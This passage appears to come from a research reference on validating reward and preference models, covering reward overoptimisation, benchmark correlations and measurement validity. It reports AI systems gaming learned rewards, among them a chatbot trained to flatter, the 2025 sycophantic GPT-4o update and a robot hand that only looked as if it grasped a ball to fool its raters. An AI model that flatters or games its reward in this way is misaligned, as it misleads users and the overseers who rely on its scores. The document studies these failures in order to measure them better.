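The values are six moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o proposed the superficial features, and the researchers kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, widely applicable and neutral, meaning that neither side seemed better. They drew 400 combinations of values, features and settings, wrote ten test questions for each, and asked every question after 5, 20 and 40 examples, for a total of 12,000 questions.

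Nine models gave the value-consistent answer 30 percent of the time on average, while guessing would give 50 percent. Scores ranged from 23 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. The user's values made more difference than model size. When the user favoured tradition, models chose the value-consistent answer 51 percent of the time.

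The options seem to express the intended values. Twenty people who were told which value a user put first picked the option that fitted it in 91 percent of cases. Language models did so in 95 percent, so they can tell which option fits a value once someone names it.

### What the average of 0.30 shows

The user would make the same choices in the examples whether she cares about avoiding harm or about frequent updates, so the examples don't show which feature mattered. Suppose a model starts with odds of 70 to 30 in favor of updates. Each example is equally probable under both explanations, so the odds are still 70 to 30 after 40 examples. The results fit this account, since the average was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40.

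The benchmark therefore measures what models assume about people before they see any choices, more than how well they learn from those choices. Tossing a coin would give an average of 0.50, but that isn't the right answer either. There is no right answer, because the user is invented and has no real preference. A sensible person might also guess updates, which are easy to notice and a common reason for choosing one product over another.

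An item's wording can blur the distinction further. In the legal example, test option B resolves "potential" communication errors. That sounds more like preventing harm than correcting a past mistake, so a model that had learned the user's value could reasonably choose B.

The best evidence against the models comes from a follow-up in which Ashkinaze and colleagues told them to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences. The instruction specified which kind of feature should count, but the average rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. Crowdworkers who gave a definite answer classified the benchmark's values and chosen features as intended about 90 percent of the time, so most people would probably have understood the instruction, even though a feature such as being kept informed by one's lawyer could also be considered a value. Asking the models to reason before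 answering lowered the average to 0.25.

A human baseline would help interpret these figures. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people check the items, but only the models predicted the user's choices from the examples. If people also scored about 0.30, the models would merely share a common assumption about what drives choices, whereas a human score of 0.80 would mean the models were missing something that people see. There seem to be no published human scores on the main task, or results for models released in 2026.

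The study also doesn't show what a reward model learns from preference data. The nine models read the examples in a prompt and were not trained on them, and real datasets rarely contain two features that always coincide. Even a few examples that separate the features can greatly change which explanation is more likely. Suppose the user follows whichever feature she cares about 75 percent of the time. Each separating example in which she chooses according to the value then multiplies the odds of the value explanation by 0.75/0.25, or 3. Two such examples would raise its probability from 30 to 79 percent. Adding separating examples to the prompts would make the benchmark a test of learning, and using real people's choices would provide correct answers.

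### What a label on a score warrants

Some reward models give each answer several labelled scores. ArmoRM, an open model, gives 19, with labels such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "safety", and combines them into one reward. If the labels are accurate, a developer can see why an answer earned a high reward.

An audit compared each of the 19 scores with human judgements in three datasets. A score passed if it ranked the two answers in the same order as people had in at least 65 percent of pairs, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

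| Dataset | Pairs | Scores that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench, with pairs designed to test particular abilities | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, with ratings of several qualities | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The audit's summary is too harsh in reporting that only one score predicted choices above chance on HH-RLHF. With 800 pairs, random guessing would nearly always be right between 46 and 54 percent of the time. The truthfulness score reached 59.9 percent, which is clearly above chance but below the threshold. Only readability met the threshold, and it was also the only score that failed on HelpSteer2.

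Predicting which answer people prefer overall is also the wrong test for many labels. The verbosity score agreed with 39 percent of the choices in HH-RLHF, but with 95 percent of the ratings on HelpSteer2 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity. It may have measured verbosity well in both cases, if people usually chose the less wordy answer in HH-RLHF. The helpfulness score agreed with 42.9 percent of the HH-RLHF choices, but in some of those pairs people were choosing the less harmful answer, which may have been a refusal. Such pairs may have been especially common in the audit because it used the first 800 pairs in the dataset instead of a random sample.

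ArmoRM's scores may not measure different things. Its safety and honesty scores had a correlation of .86. On about 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly more helpful, the helpfulness score was higher for that answer 67 percent of the time, and the safety score was higher for it 71 percent of the time. The four-point difference could be chance, but a score that responded only to safety should have favored the more helpful answer about half the time, unless the more helpful answers were also safer. They may have been, because the audit matched the answers on qualities such as correctness and length but not on safety.

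SEAL examined which features an unlabelled reward responds to. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each HH-RLHF answer for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward with the others held constant. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. Under the logit choice model with β = 1, the reward model would favour a harmless answer over an otherwise similar harmful one with probability 0.89, and an eloquent answer over an otherwise similar plain one with probability 0.69.

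An earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on HH-RLHF, scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones and eloquent answers 1.40 points higher than plain ones. Training on the dataset therefore moved the reward in the intended direction, though eloquence still affects it.

The final version contradicted the human choice in 26 percent of all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human in only 34 percent of the pairs where both versions had contradicted the human choice and GPT-4 Turbo had a preference. Revel and colleagues think that many of these human choices were noisy. That is plausible, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of the pairs, but two language models can also share a bias. The study defines harmlessness by GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and some labels changed when the researchers used another model.

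A model may also learn something other than what the labels on its training data describe. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a language model on pairs of solutions to mathematical problems. Such training usually marks a correct solution as better and an incorrect one as worse. When they reversed the marks, the model still improved on mathematics tests. It scored about 71.1 percent before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 percent after training on any of the four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions. The usual arrangement worked best, but the model had evidently learned something besides correctness, perhaps from the reasoning in the solutions. These pairs did not record human preferences, but the same could happen with pairs labelled "more honest" and "less honest".

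Researchers also cannot tell from a value's name what else will change when a model learns it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour shifted on up to 65 others. The values came from Anthropic's document describing how its models should behave. How much training on one value affected another had a correlation of only .05 with the similarity of their written descriptions, but .45 with the similarity of the models' internal activity when they applied the two values.

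The label "honesty" on a score is evidence of what its designers meant to measure. To read a high score as a sign of honesty, a developer needs evidence that the score separates honest from dishonest answers when they are equally long, fluent and harmless. The score should also stay the same when an answer becomes safer but no more honest. Even then, the label describes the answer, not whether the people who rated such answers value honesty.

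### Matching choices without matching reasons

A model can avoid superficial cues and still predict someone's choices for reasons other than that person's own. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in reasoning by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants said which facts about patients should matter, chose between two patients in each of three cases, and explained their choices. Two of the cases came from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, where participants had often changed their answers to those cases.

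In one case, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the kidney and patient B would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One chose A because A had a dependent, and ten years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". A second participant thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. A model that predicts A is right about both participants. If B had waited longer, the second participant would presumably switch to B, but the first might not.

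People can also give weight to the same fact for different reasons. Some participants counted time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some because they thought those who had waited longest should go first. Some counted smoking or drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for the habit. If a new drug made transplants work as well in smokers as in nonsmokers, someone worried about the kidney would stop counting smoking, but someone who blames the patient would not. Without such a drug, the two people might make identical choices, and a model fitted to those choices would have no basis for predicting that they would respond differently to the drug.

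Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated features in ways that the usual weighted sum can't represent. One of them cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose she treats having any dependents as equal to 6 extra years of life. A weighted sum fitted only to patients with zero or one dependent will learn that each dependent is worth 6 years.

| | Patient C | Patient D |
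|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life gained | 8 | 16 |
| Total by the fitted weights | 3 × 6 + 8 = 26 | 1 × 6 + 16 = 22 |
| Total by her own rule | 6 + 8 = 14 | 6 + 16 = 22 |

The model chooses C and she chooses D, although the model may have matched all her earlier choices. Other participants made the weight of one feature depend on another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young. Six of the 20 were unsure of some judgements, and four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it. A model fitted to their final choices would not represent these doubts or the reasons people changed their minds.

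Keswani and colleagues did not fit models to these choices, so the interviews don't show how often a weighted sum would be wrong. Many participants even picked weighting and adding as the strategy closest to their own, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. They may have partly constructed their explanations afterward, since people don't always know why they chose something. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could represent the thresholds, but it would still need data that separate one reason from another.

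*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself. It is based on games that reveal how people weigh their own payoffs against those of others. In such games, a researcher can vary payoffs freely to create choices that separate one motive from another. In the kidney cases, a researcher could not separate urgency from fairness by varying the waiting time alone. They would have to think of both reasons and then add a fact such as how ill each patient is. Choices can therefore reveal a person's reason, but only if the model includes that reason and the options separate it from the others.

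Asking people can reveal reasons for their choices that the researcher hasn't thought of. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fits a model to people's choices, for example between films, and in one version puts the model's three strongest inferences into words. Participants can affirm or remove each one. They later judge two models' predictions on a pair of options where the models disagree, which is where a wrong reason is most likely to show.

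The reasons people give for their choices can be wrong, so they are most convincing when new choices match them. If someone says she values candour, she should still pick the candid answer when it is shorter, plainer and less flattering than the alternative. If the model also predicts that choice, it has passed a test that a model relying on length or flattery would fail.

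## Test the learned preference in new situations and under optimisation

A model may learn the right reasons for a person's choices, but only for the kind of choices it was trained on. That is not enough for a level 3 claim, which also covers new situations and optimised answers. Researchers can test a learned preference in three ways, each harder to pass than the last.

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
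|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | The woman judges 100 more pairs of answers about quarrels at work | The model learned details of the old pairs |
| New situations or people | She judges advice about her landlord, or a colleague judges the advice about work | The model learned something that holds only at work, or only for her |
| Options produced by optimisation | A chatbot trains to score well with the model, and she judges what it then writes | The chatbot found answers that the model overrates |

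### New examples, situations and people

Most papers report only how well a model predicts new examples of the kind it was trained on. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF pairs and tested them on other pairs from that dataset. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of preferred from rejected answers gives 1. When the models also received each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84.

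That is an improvement at predicting HH-RLHF choices, but it may not carry over to other choices. For example, whether an answer is a refusal can predict people's choices well in a dataset full of dangerous requests but badly in one about cooking.

Results from new situations take more care to interpret, because a drop in accuracy has two possible causes. Suppose the woman's model predicts 73 percent of her choices about work but only 62 percent of her choices about her landlord. The model may have failed to learn what she wants, or her choices about her landlord may be harder to predict. A researcher can check by training a second model on as many choices about her landlord as the first model had about work. If the second model reaches only 64 percent, the first lost little accuracy by moving to a new subject. If it reaches 75 percent, the first model learned something specific to work.

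Earlier studies of learned rewards had mostly trained an agent and its reward function together, then checked how well that agent performed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues instead used learned rewards to train new agents from scratch, and found that the rewards can fail. A likely reason is that a reward function only has to be right about the situations its original agent gets into, and a new agent may get into others. Similarly, in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's robot simulations, reward in one layout was often a weak guide to reward in another.

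### Why optimisation is the hardest test

Besides reinforcement learning, developers can optimise a chatbot's answers by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees the one that the preference model scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the preference model overrates it. Both methods favour high-scoring answers, so they produce more overrated answers than random sampling would.

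Suppose a chatbot can give ten answers to a question. Nine of them are worth from 1 to 9 points to the woman, and the model scores these correctly. The tenth is a flattering answer that is worth nothing to her, but the model scores it 10. If she always picks the answer that is worth more to her, the model ranks 36 of the 45 pairs of answers correctly, so its agreement accuracy is 80 percent. The table shows what happens when the chatbot writes several of these answers at random and gives her the one with the highest score.

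| Answers written | Average score of the answer shown | Average worth to her | Chance that she sees the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 20% |
| 3 | 8.25 | 5.25 | 30% |
| 5 | 9.17 | 4.17 | 50% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0 | 100% |

A little optimisation helps her, but more leaves her worse off than none, even though the scores improve steadily.

The direction of the mistake matters a great deal. If the model had instead ranked the best of the ten answers last, it would also have ordered 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, so its agreement accuracy would have been the same. But choosing the top-scoring answer would then have given her the second-best one.

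Reward models also overrate features in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This would hardly matter for ranking ordinary answers if few of them contained an apology, but a chatbot trained on those scores could learn to apologise all the time.

### Why low error is no guarantee

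In the example, 80 percent accuracy might have served as a warning, but the result can be just as bad when accuracy is much higher. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers is flattering, and the model ranks all the others correctly, so that it is wrong about only 0.2 percent of random pairs. If the chatbot writes 1,000 answers and shows the one with the top score, the woman still sees a flattering answer 63 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning could lead the chatbot to write only flattering answers.

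Fluri and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For any average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to very bad behaviour once a system optimises it. For any one distribution, a low enough error does rule this out, but how low it must be depends on how rarely the data cover the behaviour that optimisation will lead to. They also show that the problem can persist when developers penalise the system for moving far from its original behaviour, as is standard in RLHF.

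These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. There are also ways to lower the risk. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a system trained on a reward fitted in the usual way can fail where one trained with a "pessimistic" method succeeds. A pessimistic method lowers the scores of options with little data, so an option needs evidence to score highly. It works only if the data cover good behaviour well enough.

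### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. The experiment would have needed a very large number of human judgements, so they used a reward model instead of people. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

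As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot's answers from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 5.

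Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. Suppose each score is an answer's true worth plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be worth only 2 points more than average, because half of the apparent advantage is luck, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always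 better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about people because the gold model is an imperfect imitation of them. Where the gold model is wrong about people, the smaller models learn the same mistake, and the gold model then scores the result highly. The experiment therefore measures only the errors the smaller models make in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people who judged it approved of what they saw, so a model that copied their judgements perfectly would have scored it highly too.

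Later work has the same limitation. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and left testing with human preferences to future work. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons, then found the amount of optimisation that produced the highest gold score for each. The improvement in gold score at that point grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 40 percent.

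### Whether benchmark scores predict the result of training

Training a chatbot with every available reward model would be expensive, so developers often compare reward models on a benchmark first. A paper may also cite a high benchmark score as a sign that its reward model is good enough to train with. Recent studies seem to conflict on whether this is justified.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from the same chatbot on seven sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the chosen answers did.

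They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. They don't report how the reward models' scores correlated with the performance of the resulting chatbots, but their published scores give a correlation of 0.72. This is misleadingly high because it depends on three very poor reward models, including one that scored 6.1 percent, far worse than guessing. Among the other 14, which all scored at least 49.8 percent, the correlation is −0.72, so chatbots trained with higher-scoring reward models tended to do worse.

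The outcome seems to depend on whether the reward model suited the chatbot. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Chatbot's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the chatbot's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
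| Three built on a different version of the underlying model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing from 16 answers, but training with it raised the chatbot's score by only 0.4 points. The results also include a small test of transfer to new situations, in which the two reward models trained on different prompts did worse than the nine trained on similar prompts.

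*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.7 against 74.1 percent, 88.5 against 87.9 percent, and 65.1 against 65.2 percent. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same chatbot. Both copies' rewards rose steadily, but on separate tests the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

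To find out why, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' reasons. In one example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, while the other is cold. A judge may correctly prefer the sympathetic answer but give the list as its reason. A chatbot trained by such a judge could learn to write lists. On the first benchmark, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

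Across seven judges, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbot's later performance, depending on the benchmark. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reason matched too, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, their published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with matching reasons. Checking the reasons still helps, but six judges are too few to tell how much. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. A judge's stated reason also may not be what led to its choice.

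Judges that reason at length are not always safer to train with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before answering with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test sets but usually did worse when used to train a chatbot. The measure of success was again a learned gold model.

The evidence is weaker still for individual people's preferences. In their study of personalised reward models, Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the answers that a small chatbot produced with each one. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use. But with only six models,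 unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The narrow margins of error they report for each model's accuracy don't make up for the small number of models.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three worst |
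| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best of 16 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 (ranks) |

The high and low correlations can both be accurate. Choosing the best of 16 answers is mild optimisation, and the chatbot would have written all 16 anyway, so a benchmark made of ordinary answers is a fair test of that task. Reinforcement learning can lead a chatbot to write answers unlike any in the benchmark, and those are the answers on which a fault like RRM-32B's causes harm.

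The studies also differed in how much their reward models varied in quality. The 113 in RewardBench 2 ranged from very poor to very good, which a benchmark can easily tell apart, while Lai and colleagues' seven judges were all within about 3.5 points of one another on the first benchmark. A benchmark score is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but is little help in deciding which of several decent ones is safe to optimise. Malik and colleagues similarly conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

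None of these correlations is direct evidence about human preferences. Malik and colleagues mostly measured whether the chatbot solved problems correctly, and Ma and colleagues had a language model judge the answers against written descriptions of what each user wanted. A level 3 claim is supported only if the people whose preferences it describes judge the optimised answers themselves.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

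A case from 2025 shows that human judgements of the optimised answers may not be enough either. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model's answers sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

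OpenAI trains its models with a mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the post contains no measurements that separate the effects of the changes.

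Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, including thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery | None in the release process |

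OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, but later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The user trial rightly had real people judge the optimised answers, but they judged them in much the same way as the users whose clicks had helped to train the model, by showing whether they liked an answer at the time. If people tend to approve of flattery when they read it, the training signal and the trial will both favour flattery, and we can't tell from their agreement whether approval was a good sign of what people want. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this mismatch between labels and wishes. The expert testers, who used a different method, provided the evidence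 that pointed to the problem.

It is less clear what the users preferred. They may have enjoyed the flattery at first and grown tired of it, in which case the trial failed to predict their later judgement. They may have kept liking it while OpenAI decided that it was bad for them, in which case the trial measured their preference correctly and the disagreement was about values. Or the small group in the trial may have differed from other users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. OpenAI has not published data that would decide between these explanations. It reversed the release on its own judgement, based on two days of early use, feedback from users and internal signals.

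A study could test whether the learned preference survives optimisation by asking the same people to judge a chatbot's answers twice. Suppose a woman wants advice about a quarrel at work and compares answers from several stages of the chatbot's training, without knowing which stage each came from. She says immediately which answer she prefers, follows its advice, and a month later says which answer she would rather have had. If both judgements favour the later stages, the learned preference has survived optimisation. If only the first does, the chatbot has learned to write answers she likes while reading them.

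## Decide which wording the evidence supports

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes an approach from educational testing that helps researchers decide what they can claim when a study passes some checks on a learned preference and skips others. They first write down the claim and every inference that leads to it from the scores, then examine the evidence for each inference separately. More ambitious claims need more support.

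Kane distinguishes five inferences for a theoretical construct such as intelligence. Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021) apply them to a health literacy questionnaire in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*. These inferences can also be applied to the woman who compares chatbot answers about quarrels at work.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
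| Scoring | The data show the answer she meant to pick | She taps the wrong button |
| Generalisation | She would pick in the same way on similar pairs and on other days | The test pairs were unusually easy |
| Extrapolation | Her picks on the screen reflect the advice she wants in real life | She wants different advice when she has to follow it |
| Theory-based interpretation | She picks these answers because she values candour | She picks them because they are longer |
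| Implications | A chatbot trained on the model would serve her well | The chatbot learns to flatter her |

Hawkins and colleagues found 57 pieces of evidence about their questionnaire in 11 articles and sorted them by the inference each one addressed. They did not judge the quality of the evidence, but sorting it this way can reveal an inference that nobody has tested, even when there is a lot of evidence overall.

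Kane compares the inferences to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A million more picks would strengthen the generalisation inference but not show that candour explains the picks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into a single score. A model scoring 95 for predicting picks and 15 for holding up under optimisation would average 55, the same as a model scoring 55 on both.

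*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that well-supported inferences can also fail to support a conclusion that combines them. Suppose one study finds that hired labellers repeat 90 percent of their picks, and another finds that a reward model predicts 75 percent of the picks made by users of an app. Both findings may be right, but together they do not show that the model captures stable preferences, because neither study checked whether the app's users repeat their picks. Reynolds recommends comparing the studies' objects, populations, conditions, outcomes and periods before combining their results.

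Sometimes a direct study can replace the chain of inferences. If people lived with a robot for a month and still preferred its behaviour to the alternatives, researchers would not have to infer that preference from button presses in a laboratory.

### Two measurement frameworks for AI

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the theory of measurement to computer systems that score people. It recommends checking test–retest reliability and seven aspects of construct validity. These are convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, along with face validity (the measurements look plausible), content validity (they cover the whole construct), hypothesis validity (they support substantive hypotheses about the construct) and consequential validity (using them has acceptable consequences).

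Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from out-of-sample prediction, or predicting new cases of the same kind. One of their examples is software that US health programmes used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's future care as a measure of need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Software like this could predict new patients' costs very well and still be a poor measure of need.

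Agreement accuracy is also out-of-sample prediction, because the model predicts more of the same kind of response it was fitted to. To show predictive validity, researchers would have to use the model to predict something else that depends on the woman's preferences, such as which advice she follows. A second reward model trained on the same clicks would not provide convergent evidence either. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example of risk scores for reoffending, which may agree with each other because they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

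In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) focus more on the steps before data collection. They recommend defining a broad idea explicitly, then building an instrument that fits the definition, and only then taking measurements. Candour, for example, might be defined as "telling someone about a likely bad outcome even if they would rather not hear it". The instrument would include the pairs of answers, the instructions and the formula that turns choices into rewards.

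Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without explicitly defining the concept. An explicit definition lets people without technical training object early. One of them might point out, for example, that a candid adviser also admits to being unsure. If the researchers agree, they need pairs of answers that differ in whether they admit uncertainty.

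### Criteria for each level of claim

The criteria below are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. Following Kane, they require separate support for each step, and they use the kinds of evidence recommended in the two frameworks. Each level also requires the evidence for the levels before it. The figures in the sample sentences are invented.

| Claim level | Required evidence | What defeats the claim | What an author may then write |
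|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts responses | The model predicts held-out picks better than simple baselines do | A rule such as "choose the longer answer" does as well | "The model predicted 73 of her next 100 picks between answers about quarrels at work. Always choosing the longer answer predicted 52." |
| 2. Captures stable preferences | She repeats her picks in a later session, a second way of asking gives the same ranking, and so does another model of human choice | Her repeated picks agree no more often than chance, her answers follow the wording, or an equally plausible model gives a different ranking | "The model has learned which advice about quarrels at work she prefers. She repeated 88 percent of her picks two weeks later, and her ratings gave the same ranking." |
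| 3. Captures preferences that hold in new situations and under optimisation | The model predicts her picks on new subjects, and she judges answers optimised for a high score, both at once and later | The scores rise while her own judgements get worse | "On subjects she had never judged, she preferred the answers of a chatbot trained on the model, both when she read them and a month later." |
| 4. Captures endorsed values | The model predicts her picks when the value and its usual cues favour different answers, and she endorses the value on reflection | The model follows the cue, or she rejects the value after thinking about it | "The model has learned that she values candour in advice. It correctly predicts that she picks candid answers even when they are short and unflattering, and she stands by those picks." |

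A level 1 sentence can be true without a baseline, but readers then can't tell whether the model learned anything beyond an obvious rule.

For the other model of human choice at level 2, researchers can add a term for each answer's position on the screen, or a separate β for each person, and refit the rewards. If the ranking stays the same, it does not depend on one particular formula, but it still depends on the assumption in both models that people tend to pick what they prefer.

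A level 3 sentence should also include the strength of the optimisation, since a model that works when picking the best of 16 answers may still fail under reinforcement learning. Someone who only wants to describe a person's values can leave out the optimised answers, but should then add that nobody has tested the model under optimisation.

The endorsement at level 4 needs a comparison too. People who read "You value candour" may agree because it sounds flattering. Researchers can show half the participants values that a model inferred from someone else's choices, without telling them. If this group endorses those values as readily as the other half endorse their own, the endorsements are not evidence that the model got anyone's values right. Researchers should also describe the downsides of acting on the value, such as a quarrel with the manager, and ask participants again later whether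 they endorse it.

### Why there is no pass mark

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that no accuracy threshold can establish validity for every use. The evidence needed depends on how serious the errors are, who suffers from them, whether they can be undone and what the alternatives are. Wallach and colleagues also think there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence.

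Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. Thresholds like these make sense for questions with a right answer, such as whether an AI agent booked the requested flight, but less sense for preferences, because people who want different things should disagree.

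Even one person's repeated picks could give an alpha below Caban's lowest threshold. If the woman picks the left and right answers equally often and repeats 80 percent of her picks, alpha is about 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. Someone with real but fairly weak preferences could easily produce that value. It is better to report the repeat rate and choose wording that fits it.

### When an author may write "human"

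At every level, the sample of people must support the word "human." *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which broader inferences require stronger conditions and more evidence that those conditions hold.

Collecting more picks from each person can't make up for sampling too few people. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers choose 10 people at random, the average accuracy has a margin of error of at least about 6 points, however many picks each person makes. With 100 people, the minimum is about 2 points.

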